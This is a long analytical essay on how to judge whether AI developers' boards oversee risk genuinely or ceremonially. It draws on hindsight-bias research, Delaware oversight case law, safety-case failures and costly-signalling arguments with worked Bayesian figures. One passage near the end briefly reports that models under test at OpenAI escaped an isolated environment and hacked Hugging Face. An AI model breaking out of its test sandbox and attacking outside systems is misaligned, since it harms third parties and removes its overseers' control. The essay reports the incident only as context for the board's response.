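Hindsight bias affects professional judges too. In *Inside the Judicial Mind*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich tested 167 federal magistrate judges for five common errors of judgment, including hindsight bias, and found that each had a significant effect. The judges did somewhat better than lay people on two of the five, but not on hindsight bias. *Hindsight Evidence* also describes a study of administrative law judges who considered whether a store had improperly detained a Black teenager because of his race. They were more likely to say that it had when the search turned up no stolen goods, although the store's staff could not have known the result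 when they stopped him.

Researchers have tested far fewer judges than students for hindsight bias. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises a 2016 study that found this bias in judges' negligence decisions, though the researchers called the earlier evidence on judges "sparse and mixed".

### Good decisions that turn out badly

To isolate outcome bias, an experimenter has to fix the probabilities so that the result cannot change anyone's view of the risk. Baron and Hershey (1988) did this with medical decisions in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*. In one case, chest pain kept a 55-year-old man from working. An operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician went ahead with it. Twenty undergraduates rated the quality of the physician's thinking from −3 (incorrect and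 inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died.

Across all matched pairs of cases, students preferred the decision with the good result 44% of the time and the one with the bad result 9% of the time, and otherwise rated the two equally. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should have taken the result into account. Seven said no but still showed the bias.

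In another experiment, students rated people who gambled for money. A roulette wheel settled each gamble, so that the students could not suspect the gamblers of knowing more than they did. On a scale from −30 to 30, the students gave an average of 7.5 to a man who gave up a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300 and won, and −6.5 to a man who made the same choice and lost.

Students also considered how a gamble would have turned out when the person declined it. They rated a man who accepted the $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. People could likewise judge directors more harshly for holding back a model if a rival releases a similar one and nothing goes wrong.

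This finding has held up better than Fischhoff's. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart operation case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. Ratings of the decision differed between success and failure by about 0.8 standard deviations in one version and 1.1 in the other. The difference was still 0.64 among people who said that outcomes should not count.

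### What reduces the biases

*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect. Kamin and Rachlinski had tried such a warning on a third group, who watched the same trial. The judge reminded them that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways events might have gone differently. Of that group, 56% found the city liable, almost the same share as without the warning.

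In earlier studies that Kamin and Rachlinski review, hindsight bias persisted when people were urged to try harder or paid for unbiased answers. Some experimenters had more success when they made participants write down reasons why another outcome could have happened, which is more demanding than asking them to imagine one. No known method removed the bias completely. Courts could also split a trial so that jurors decide whether the defendant was careful before they hear about the harm, but jurors can usually guess from the fact of the trial that harm occurred.

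### How Delaware judges deal with hindsight

Judges in Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, mostly avoid the problem by not judging whether directors' decisions were wise. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Shareholders must rebut that presumption, for example by showing a conflict of interest, before the court will consider the merits of the decision.

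One argument for the rule is that directors would refuse worthwhile risks if they expected judges to punish every bad result. Similarly, in the mathematical model in *How to Design Auditor Liability When Judges Suffer from Hindsight Bias* (Bigus and Georgiou, 2025), auditors who expect biased judges are likely to put in excessive effort, and a cap on their liability generally does not fix this. It is less clear that extra caution would be wasteful at an AI developer, because people outside the company would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe.

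The business judgment rule protects directors' decisions. When directors may never have considered a risk at all, Delaware courts apply the Caremark duty, named after a health care company that paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors who referred patients. In 1996 Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement with the company's shareholders and wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to have a system that brings them the information they need. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) and said directors breach it if they fail to set up any reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it. In both cases shareholders must show bad faith, so careless oversight is not enough.

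Citigroup's shareholders sued its directors for breaching this duty after the bank lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages, arguing that the directors had ignored clear signs of trouble in the housing market. Chancellor William Chandler dismissed the oversight claims in 2009. He distinguished between failing to notice lawbreaking by employees and misjudging a business risk, and thought it almost impossible for a court to tell in hindsight whether directors had evaluated a business risk properly. The bank also had an audit and risk management committee, which met 11 times in 2006 and 12 times in 2007.

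The board of Blue Bell Creameries had no committee for food safety. In 2015, listeria in the company's ice cream killed three people. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder's suit to proceed. Blue Bell made only ice cream, so food safety was "mission critical", but the complaint described a board with no regular schedule for discussing it and no rule that managers must report on it. Managers had received repeated warnings of contamination, and the minutes contained no sign that the directors heard about them. The company argued that it had followed food safety regulations and that inspectors had visited its plants, but the judges said this did not show any effort by the board itself.

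Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn reasoned the same way about Boeing in 2021. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft had crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, the directors did not discuss it regularly, and no process brought employees' safety complaints to them. Zurn also treated the first crash as a warning the board should have investigated. Neither ruling decided that the directors had breached their duty, because courts at that early stage assume the plaintiffs' allegations are true. The Boeing case then settled for $237.5 million.

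This approach removes much of the hindsight problem. A judge can check whether Blue Bell's board had a food safety committee in 2014 without estimating how likely an outbreak seemed at the time. Some of the problem remains because somebody has to decide which risk was central. That was easy for an ice cream maker and an aircraft manufacturer. After an AI catastrophe, shareholders could argue that the board should have had a committee for whichever hazard caused it.

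### What the legal test rewards

A board can pass the Caremark test with procedures that never change a decision. Shareholders usually demand company records before they sue, and if the minutes don't mention a subject, judges may infer that the directors never discussed it. Lawyers therefore have good reason to recommend a safety committee, a standing agenda item, and minutes that mention both. Since March 2025, a Delaware statute has limited most of these demands to formal papers such as minutes and board materials, which gives companies even more reason to prepare those papers carefully.

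Some of the resulting procedures are useful. A standing agenda item gives engineers a way to report bad news to the directors, which Boeing apparently lacked. But as more boards follow the same legal advice, it becomes harder to tell from their committees which boards would stop a launch.

Boeing's board set up an Aerospace Safety Committee in 2019, after the second 737 MAX crash. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because Boeing's factory had left out the four bolts meant to hold it in place. The accident is some evidence against the committee, but even an attentive committee could have missed this error on one aircraft.

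Winning in court also doesn't show that a board oversaw risk well. Citigroup's directors won because the shareholders could not show bad faith, and a ceremonial board can often avoid a finding of bad faith by meeting regularly and keeping records. These suits also seek money for the company, not an assessment of whether a credible warning would have changed a decision.

### Why a disaster is still evidence

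Judging a decision by its result is sometimes justified. Baron and Hershey gave the main reason in 1988. The students in their study knew everything the physician knew, but observers outside the laboratory seldom have all the decision-maker's information, and a bad result is a clue to what they don't know. Baron and Hershey wrote that if an observer knows only that a space shuttle was lost, it is reasonable to start by suspecting a bad decision. In *Judgment by outcomes*, Hershey and Baron (1992) asked when judging by results is justified. According to Lipshitz's reply, *Judgment by Outcomes* (1995), they criticised research on the practice for failing to establish that it was a bias.

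*Hindsight Evidence* proposes a rule for courts that also uses the likelihood ratio. An outcome is relevant to the extent that it was more likely under one side's account of events than under the other's. In one of the essay's examples, a police officer shot a driver and said the man had reached quickly into his coat, as if for a weapon. The driver had no weapon. A majority of the appeals court held this irrelevant because the officer could not have known it. The dissenting judges thought it helped in deciding whether the driver had moved that way and whether to believe the officer. A disaster can similarly cast doubt on directors' claims that nothing they received was alarming.

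Lipshitz objected that Hershey and Baron's argument was a probabilistic version of a familiar fallacy: bad decisions tend to produce bad results, this result was bad, so the decision was probably bad. The inference fails in that form because it leaves out how often good decisions lead to the same result and how common bad decisions are, both of which Bayes' theorem includes.

At the earlier rates, a disaster is ten times as likely under poor oversight (1% a year) as under good oversight (0.1% a year). Someone who thought beforehand that there was a 20% chance oversight was poor had odds of 1 to 4. The disaster raises those odds to 10 to 4, a probability of about 71%. Ten prior years without a disaster would lower that only to 70%.

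The remaining 29% is the chance that a good board had bad luck. It would be larger if good oversight prevented fewer disasters:

| Suspicion before the disaster | After it, if poor oversight doubles the risk | After it, if poor oversight multiplies the risk by ten |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 34% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% |
| 50% | 67% | 91% |

How much we can learn about a board from a disaster therefore depends on how much difference the board could have made. If the main causes lay in engineering that no director could realistically have influenced, even a terrible disaster tells us little about how well the directors did their job.

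The disaster should also count for less as investigators learn more about what the directors knew and why they acted as they did. If investigators could establish both exactly, the outcome would add nothing to a judgment of the decision. Baron and Hershey think outcomes are especially useful when decision makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew. Directors often have that motive after a disaster, so investigators can rarely ignore the outcome altogether.

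Investigators can mistakenly count a disaster twice as evidence against the board. Suppose that, after taking the disaster into account, they see a 71% chance that the board was poor. They then find an old memo that a reader unaware of the disaster would consider twice as likely to turn up under a poor board as under a good one. If the memo is independent evidence, it should raise their estimate to 83%. If knowing about the disaster leads them to treat the memo as six times as likely instead, their estimate rises to 94%. The extra 11 percentage points come from counting the disaster again.

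Even a correct calculation comes too late when the harm is irreversible. Shareholders can replace the directors of an ice cream company after an outbreak, and the new directors may prevent another one. But if an AI model helped someone start a pandemic, choosing a better board afterward would be too late to prevent it.

### What a fair inquiry would reconstruct

To judge directors fairly, investigators would ask what the directors knew at each board meeting, what they asked and what they could have found out, using only documents that existed by that date. What the directors knew is the easiest to establish, because papers and messages are dated. Recollections deserve less weight, because Fischhoff and Beyth's participants misremembered their own forecasts.

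The file should also include warnings that were not followed by harm. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote of the attack on Pearl Harbor that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear". If a board received forty warnings of similar strength in a year and harm followed one of them, investigators have to ask whether the board could have told that one from the others, or should have acted on all forty.

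Minutes often leave out what directors asked, but their questions may have left traces elsewhere, such as a memo managers wrote in reply, a test rerun after a meeting, or a changed launch date. Two boards might receive the same bland summary and the same false reassurance, but directors who asked what the summary left out did their job better than those who moved on to the next item.

Whether directors could have known about a danger depends on whether the information existed inside the company at the time and whether they had a reason to ask for it. Blue Bell's managers had the contamination reports, and any director of an ice cream company has a reason to ask about contamination. If managers lie in answer to a direct question, the failure is mainly theirs. If nobody at the company had run the test that would have revealed the danger, investigators would have to ask whether a reasonable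 director would have requested it. Hindsight distorts this judgment the most, because the need for the test seems obvious once everyone knows what it would have found.

Kamin and Rachlinski's method could be adapted to check that last judgment. Investigators could remove the outcome from the file, mix the file with others from launches that went well, and ask experienced directors from other industries what they would have requested and decided. If most of them would have launched too, the board's decision was at least ordinary, though ordinary practice may be poor. The directors must not recognise the case, however, and finding such directors may be impossible after a well-known catastrophe. An outside reviewer who recorded a judgment of the same file before the launch would not have that problem.

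## Which signs of oversight can be staged, and which are hard to fake?

Ceremonial oversight is easy to set up, since lawyers can draft a safety committee's charter in a week. It doesn't require anyone to be dishonest, and researchers who study organisations have found several reasons why sincere people keep up procedures that have little effect on their work.

### How formal rules come apart from daily work

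The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations often adopt a formal structure because governments, professions and the public expect it. A company without a personnel department looks negligent, and may struggle to defend itself in a dispute, whether or not the department would improve its work. Meyer and Rowan used this to explain why organisations in the same field have such similar structures, which was usually attributed to efficiency.

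Rules that satisfy outsiders often suit the work badly. Dropping them would lose an organisation support, and following them would make it work less well, so many organisations keep the rules on paper and let staff work as they think best. Meyer and Rowan called this gap decoupling. Managers protect it by avoiding close inspection and assuming that colleagues act in good faith. Directors on a decoupled committee may therefore believe in it, so an outsider learns little from hearing them say they take safety seriously.

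Michael Power (1997), an accounting professor, described a related problem in *The Audit Society*. Auditing had spread through British hospitals, universities and local government, but inspecting the work itself was expensive and required expertise. So auditors checked whether each organisation had a system for controlling its own work, and organisations learned to produce records that auditors could check. Similarly, an auditor at an AI developer might confirm that every model had a signed risk assessment without judging whether any assessment was right. Power also saw the opposite of decoupling, in which staff reshape their work around what auditors count. Transocean's crew did something similar when they filled in unnecessary safety cards to meet a quota.

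Legal rules other than the Caremark test also reward procedures. Kimberly Krawiec pointed out in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) that American courts and prosecutors treat a company more leniently if it has a programme to prevent misconduct. They can easily see that a programme exists but not whether it works, so a company can get much of the legal benefit from a cosmetic one. Krawiec found little evidence that compliance programmes reduce misconduct.

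The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but people now apply Goodhart's law to almost any measure that becomes a target. The hours directors spend on safety may be a fair guide to their interest in it when nobody rates boards on them. If a ratings firm starts to score boards on those hours, indifferent boards will schedule longer meetings, and the hours will become a less reliable guide.

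Some signs carry no information even before anyone rewards companies for showing them. Lévesque (2026) observes in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that leading AI companies all purport to "benefit humanity". If good and bad companies are equally likely to make this declaration, its likelihood ratio is 1, and it doesn't help distinguish them.

### A safety case for an aircraft everyone thought was safe

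On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. According to *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013), leaked fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, led the independent review of the loss, published in 2009.

The Nimrod had a safety case, a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew it up with the defence ministry's Nimrod project team, and another company, QinetiQ, acted as independent adviser, according to the extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* reports that the safety case took four years to produce. On paper, the aircraft had expert analysis, customer review and an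 independent check.

Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the people involved treated it as a "tick-box" exercise because they widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying. They kept this assumption despite earlier incidents that should have served as a warning. The review found that when BAE Systems presented the work to its customer as finished, it had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified.

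If the people writing a safety case will conclude that the aircraft is safe whatever its condition, a favourable conclusion is about equally likely for a safe aircraft and a dangerous one. The ratio of those two probabilities is then about 1, however long the document is. The Nimrod's safety case added almost nothing to the evidence from 30 years of flying, but it looked like independent evidence, so a reader who gave weight to both was counting the flying record twice.

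In *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, Drew Rae and Rob Alexander (2017) use the term probative blindness for this problem, in which safety activity gives people more confidence than the knowledge it produces can justify. An activity has probative value only if some possible result would change what people believe about safety. A hazard workshop has none if the participants have agreed on the answer beforehand. It may still have other uses, such as training new staff, but it can be worse for an organisation than holding no workshop, because people stop looking for a danger they think somebody has already ruled out.

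When directors receive a paper recommending a launch, they can ask the assessors which test result would have led them to recommend against it, and how many earlier assessments recommended against a launch. Forty favourable assessments in a row could mean either that all forty models were safe or that the process cannot produce an unfavourable assessment. To tell the difference, the directors would need to see how the assessors handled a bad result.

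Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. Hindsight may have influenced that judgment, since he knew which hazard to look for. The open and unclassified hazards are firmer evidence, because BAE Systems had recorded them before the fire and any reader could have asked about them.

Some of the changes that followed the review went beyond paperwork. DE&S, the defence ministry's equipment and support organisation, lists the creation of the Military Aviation Authority, an independent regulator, among the most significant outcomes. Haddon-Cave also recommended that officials use PowerPoint less. He explained in a later speech that slides led the audience "to watch rather than think" (Haddon-Cave, 2017), which is a risk for any board that gets its safety briefings as a presentation.

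### How a ceremony can become a practice

A procedure adopted for show can later come to guide real decisions. In *From Ritual to Reality*, András Tilcsik (2010) followed a government agency in a post-communist country. Under outside pressure, the agency's leaders adopted a formal method for allocating its budget, but they kept dividing the money as before. To make the method look convincing, they had to hire people who could operate it, and many of them believed in it. As these employees grew in number and influence, the agency began using the method to allocate money.

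Tilcsik studied one agency, so the case shows that this can happen but not how often. It also suggests checking whether the people hired to support a safety committee stay, gain influence, and have written rules to cite against their superiors. If they do, a committee set up to please regulators may become effective.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, in July 2026. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. If such a team did break up, the reverse of Tilcsik's process could occur, with the procedures remaining after the people who took them seriously had left.

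### What the EU code asks developers to do

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. A company can show that it meets these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, which has a chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, a company writes a safety framework, identifies and analyses its models' risks, decides in advance which levels of risk are acceptable, sends the EU's AI Office a report on each model, and reports serious incidents.

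The governance duties are mostly about process. A company must make clear who oversees catastrophic risk, who manages it and who checks the managers' work. It must also give those people adequate resources and promote a healthy risk culture, in which staff can challenge decisions without fear of retaliation. An inspector can verify who holds each role from an organisation chart. Risk culture matters more to whether a warning reaches the board, but it is much harder to verify.

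The code also has some substance, since it bars a company from going ahead with a model whose risk the company has found unacceptable. But the company itself proposes the limit on acceptable risk and judges whether the model is below it. A ceremonial board could approve a lenient limit and then truthfully report that no model had ever exceeded it.

A company can produce the required document with little effort. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a public-domain template for a safety framework, with example wording and blank sections to fill in. The template is based mainly on the code's safety chapter, and METR does not necessarily regard it as an ideal framework. A template like this is as useful to a company with no interest in safety as it is to a small company with a real interest in it.

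Scoring the frameworks' contents goes further than checking that they exist. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored published frameworks on four dimensions. The median company scored 20% for risk governance, while a company that combined the industry's best commitments would have scored 75%. This 55-point gap was the widest of the four, possibly because other industries have already worked out good governance practices, whereas methods for analysing AI risk are still developing.

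A company could close most of the gap by copying paragraphs from its rivals, which would raise its score before it changed any decisions. The researchers also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. These changes may be more informative than improvements, because weakening a published promise invites criticism. A company that does it probably expected the old wording to restrict what it could do.

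### OpenAI's two frameworks

Critics accuse OpenAI of a retreat of this kind. Not For Private Gain (2026) is a coalition that campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring and regards the outcome as a major loss for the public. Its September report, signed by staff of the advocacy groups Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, compares OpenAI's main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet the EU code and the Californian law SB 53.

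The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI therefore risks a penalty for breaching the newer document, while the older one remains its own policy. The coalition calls the newer document "watered-down" and lists four commitments missing from it or weakened in it. The first four rows of the table show these commitments, and the last two show additions or stronger commitments in the newer document.

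| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model at the highest danger level | OpenAI halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards | No automatic halt; OpenAI may continue development if it finds the remaining risk acceptable |
| Outside testing | OpenAI will arrange it if it thinks a release warrants it, "when available and feasible" | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain" outside input |
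| Safety Advisory Group | Judges dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and sends recommendations to OpenAI's leaders | Makes recommendations that inform the company's justification for accepting a risk |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covers significant internal agents | Covers internal use in some cases |
| Risks covered | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks, chemical to nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
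| Harm that counts as severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |

The first row supports the critics best. The two documents describe the most dangerous level of cyber capability in almost the same words, but only the older one calls for a halt at that level. The second row supports them less, because both documents leave the decision about outside testing to OpenAI. The EU code is stricter than either, since it requires independent evaluation unless the model is similar to one already found safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator.

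Other critics doubt that the older framework was ever demanding. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, found too little in that version about how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work and concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment". If that is right, the coalition is measuring the new document against a weak standard.

OpenAI explained the newer framework's narrower scope on the day it published the document. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the older framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes internal practices that go beyond the law, while the newer one applies the relevant parts to particular regulations. The company repeated this to Fortune in September. This is a reasonable explanation for the narrower scope, but not for why OpenAI left the halt out of the document regulators can enforce.

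Since May, OpenAI has used the older framework more than the newer one in public. It tested GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under the older framework and gave Astra the highest rating for cyber capability. But it published no risk tiers for either model under the newer framework, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that OpenAI broke SB 53 at least three times this way. OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" that it complied. The newer framework leaves some room for argument, because OpenAI commits to estimating risks by tier only "where appropriate and practicable".

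Astra then tested the halt. The older framework contained no safeguards for a model at the highest level, because OpenAI expected to write them before any model reached it. On 18 August the company announced that Astra might already have reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating. By then the company had paused some work on the model, introduced new safeguards and, according to Not For Private Gain, restarted its largest training run. The coalition argues that OpenAI was improvising when it should have been applying a standard written in advance. Only OpenAI could judge whether the new safeguards were enough to lift the halt, because nobody had written down what would be sufficient.

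Neither document guarantees that directors will affect such a decision. Under the older one, OpenAI's leaders decide and the SSC "provides oversight". Under the newer one, the company's lawyers run the updating process and present material changes to the SSC "for oversight". The directors of an Irish subsidiary oversee risk for EU purposes, but a parent company can normally replace its subsidiary's directors, so their oversight is a weak check.

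### Why a sign has to be expensive to fake

The economist Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how a sign can remain informative even though everyone has a reason to imitate it. In his model, employers cannot tell productive workers, who are worth 2 to them, from unproductive ones, who are worth 1. Education teaches nothing useful here, but each unit of it requires effort worth 1 from an unproductive worker and half as much from a productive one.

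Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. The education raises a worker's pay by 1, but it costs an unproductive worker 1.5 and a productive worker only 0.75. Only the productive workers get educated, so employers are right to treat education as a sign of productivity. Both types would get the education if employers asked for just half a unit, and neither would if they asked for three.

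An expensive sign of oversight is therefore informative only if its net cost is higher for a company that is imitating oversight. A $10 million donation to safety research costs a company the same whether its board is genuine or ceremonial. A delayed launch also costs the same revenue either way, but a genuine board values the lower chance of disaster, while a ceremonial board values only whatever reputation the delay brings.

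In 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this reasoning to AI in CSET's *Decoding Intentions*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They used a classification that the political scientist Kai Quek had developed for relations between states in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*. It sorts signals by when the cost falls and whether later conduct can change it:

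- **Tying hands.** A company promises in public to do something and pays only if it breaks the promise. A safety framework works this way if someone would punish a breach.
- **Sunk costs.** The company pays at the start and cannot get the money back, for example by building a secure test site before any model needs one.
- **Instalment costs.** The company commits itself to payments that continue into the future. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new monitoring that uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what it monitors, a cost that would continue for as long as the monitoring does.
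- **Reducible costs.** The company pays at the start but can recover some of the cost later through its own actions. Research into how models work internally might later make them cheaper to monitor.

A promise constrains a company only to the extent that breaking it is penalized. SB 53's fine of $1 million is small compared with what a leading model earns, so the law probably constrains large developers more through publicity than through fines.

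Imbrie, Daniels and Toner gave the example of Anthropic, which had a version of its Claude model in 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, after OpenAI's ChatGPT had set off a rush of competing products. They interpreted the delay as a costly signal of restraint, because for as long as Anthropic waited, it went without the customers and attention that an earlier launch would have brought. Toner was an OpenAI director at the time, so this favourable view of a rival did not serve her own company.

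Anthropic clearly gave something up by delaying, and a company interested only in revenue would have been less likely to do so. But the delay is much weaker evidence about its board. Anthropic's founders had started the company out of concern about safety and may have wanted to wait. If so, the directors had nobody to overrule. Outsiders also learned the reason for the delay mainly from Anthropic. CSET acknowledges that signals can be noisy and confuse some audiences, and that making them transparent can conflict with privacy and security.

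### Four tests for a sign

This suggests that a sign of genuine board oversight should require a sacrifice that a ceremonial board would be unwilling to make. It should also go against management's interest, because a board that only approves what executives already want may have no influence on them. Someone outside the company should be able to check it, and there should be evidence that the directors were responsible for it.

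| Sign | Costly to imitate | Against management's interest | Outsiders can check it | Traceable to the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The board adopts a charter for its safety committee | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The chief executive announces a delay for safety reasons | Usually | Unclear | The delay, but not the reason | No |
| Directors block a launch and record it in private minutes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
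| Directors block a launch and an independent evaluator with access confirms why | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Real signs of oversight are rarely clear. In August 2026 OpenAI paused one form of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The pause was costly and gave other developers a chance to catch up. But the company's announcement does not mention the board, so it is better evidence about OpenAI's executives than about its directors.

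Checking whether a delay went against management's interest can also mislead. Executives sometimes want a delay because the product is unfinished or they lack server capacity, and citing safety makes them look better. A company that is behind its rivals also loses less by waiting than one about to take the lead. An observer therefore has to estimate how much that particular company lost by waiting at the time.

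Outside checking is the hardest test to pass in full. If a board blocked a model because it could attack a particular kind of software, for example, publishing the details would help attackers. But a regulator or an evaluator bound by confidentiality could see the records and confirm publicly that the directors had stopped the launch for safety reasons. Another route is sworn testimony, such as the SSC chair's in May 2026 about delays the committee had requested.

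### What one good sign is worth

The following figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose that over several years an observer would see a sign that passes all four tests at 40% of companies with genuine boards and at 5% of companies with ceremonial ones. The likelihood ratio when the sign appears is:

0.40 / 0.05 = 8

That raises a 50% belief that the board is genuine to 89%. A sceptic who started at 10% would reach 47%.

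If the sign doesn't appear, the ratio comes from the boards that lack it, which are 60% of the genuine ones and 95% of the ceremonial ones:

0.60 / 0.95 ≈ 0.63

The sign is strong evidence of genuine oversight when a board shows it. Its absence lowers a 50% belief that the oversight is genuine only to 39%, because 60% of genuine boards don't show it either. An observer who condemned every board without the sign would therefore condemn most of the genuine ones.

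A genuine board may also lack the sign because it never had an occasion to show it. Suppose that half of all boards, good or bad, receive a credible warning before a valuable launch, and that a genuine board then intervenes 80% of the time and a ceremonial one 10% of the time. These figures produce the same 40% and 5% as before, but they let the observer separate two kinds of silence:

| What the observer knows | Likelihood ratio | A 50% belief becomes |
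|---|---|---|
| The board received a warning and intervened | 8 | 89% |
| No sign, and nobody outside knows whether there was a warning | 0.63 | 39% |
| No sign, and there was no warning | 1 | 50% |
| The board received a warning and did not intervene | 0.22 | 18% |

Finding out whether the directors ever received a serious warning can therefore be more useful than searching for further signs. If they did, their silence is fairly strong evidence against the board; otherwise, it is no evidence at all. Companies rarely disclose the warnings that directors received, so most outside observers can't tell which case applies.

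### Signs that share a cause

Signs of oversight are seldom independent, so their ratios usually can't just be multiplied. If two signs with a ratio of 8 each were independent, their combined ratio would be 64, which would raise a 50% belief to 98%. But suppose that, after showing the first sign, 80% of genuine boards and 60% of ceremonial ones also show the second, because whatever prompted the first also prompts the second. The second sign then has a ratio of only 0.80 / 0.60, or about 1.3. Together the two signs have a ratio of about 10.7 and raise the belief to 91%, barely above the 89% from the first sign alone.

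For example, on 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped from an isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Within two months it had paused some training, begun rewriting its safety framework and added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the Foundation's board. An observer who gave each of these three steps a ratio of 8 and multiplied them would get 512 and feel almost certain that the board was genuine.

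But one embarrassing incident, and the pressure from the press and regulators that followed, could have produced all three whether the directors took the incident seriously or did nothing of their own accord. The observer would need to know what the directors asked for in July, before the pressure built up. Similar steps taken in a quiet month would be better evidence because they would have fewer possible explanations.

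A cautious chief executive could also be the sole reason a company delays launches, publishes unfavourable test results and brings in outside auditors, and all three practices could stop when that person leaves.

### When people start rewarding the sign

Spence's argument also explains why a good sign of oversight can stop distinguishing genuine boards from ceremonial ones. Suppose that delaying a launch costs a company $100 million, and that a genuine board values the reduction in risk at $150 million while a ceremonial board values it at nothing. If the delay also brings a reputational benefit worth $20 million, a genuine board sees a net gain of $70 million from delaying and a ceremonial board sees a net loss of $80 million, so only the genuine board delays.

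If insurers, large customers and investors learned to treat such delays as proof of good oversight, and their approval became worth $120 million, the ceremonial board would gain a net $20 million by delaying. Both kinds of board would then delay, so a delay would no longer distinguish between them. In practice the change would be gradual. For example, the share of boards that delay might rise from 40% to 60% among genuine boards and from 5% to 30% among ceremonial ones. The ratio of the two shares would then drop from 8 to 2, and a delay would raise a 50% belief that a board is genuine to only 67%.

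People outside the company may still welcome a delay that a ceremonial board orders for the sake of its reputation, because it gives testers the same extra weeks as any other delay. But it can mislead people trying to predict what the board would do when caution would earn it no praise, for instance after a warning that nobody outside the company knows about.

A legal requirement has a similar effect, because even a ceremonial board will usually obey the law. OpenAI's agreement with California required the Foundation to appoint, within a year, a second director who does not also sit on the commercial board. Christiano filled that seat on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website, says the company met the minimum requirement "but not the intent", since nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards. It also regards the timing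 as public relations.

Almost any company would therefore have made an appointment, so the appointment itself is weak evidence about the board. The choice of person is stronger evidence, because the agreement did not oblige OpenAI to pick somebody with a background in AI safety, and a board that wanted to avoid difficult questions could have found a less demanding candidate. The more the company needed to reassure its critics that month, the less the choice shows about the board.

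Evaluators could slow the decline by keeping their list of signs secret, as examiners do with their questions. But then boards that wanted to improve could not find out what the evaluators considered good oversight.

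## Have visible governance features predicted which firms withstand a crisis?

Nobody has measured how often good and bad boards at AI developers show any particular sign of oversight. Researchers have come closer in banking because the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 strained hundreds of American banks at about the same time, as house prices fell and mortgage-backed securities lost much of their value. These banks had described their boards and risk officers in public filings for years beforehand, so researchers could check which features the sturdier banks had shared.

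Hindsight could not have influenced those filings, and comparing many banks reduces the role of luck. But the governance features were not assigned at random. A cautious bank may both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid risky loans, so the two can be correlated even if the officer never stopped a risky loan.

### An index of risk management

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) asked whether banks take less dangerous risks when they have an active board committee and a strong chief risk officer, the executive who oversees risk across the whole bank. The alternative they considered was that oversight is ceremonial, and banks appoint risk managers without real power merely to satisfy regulators.

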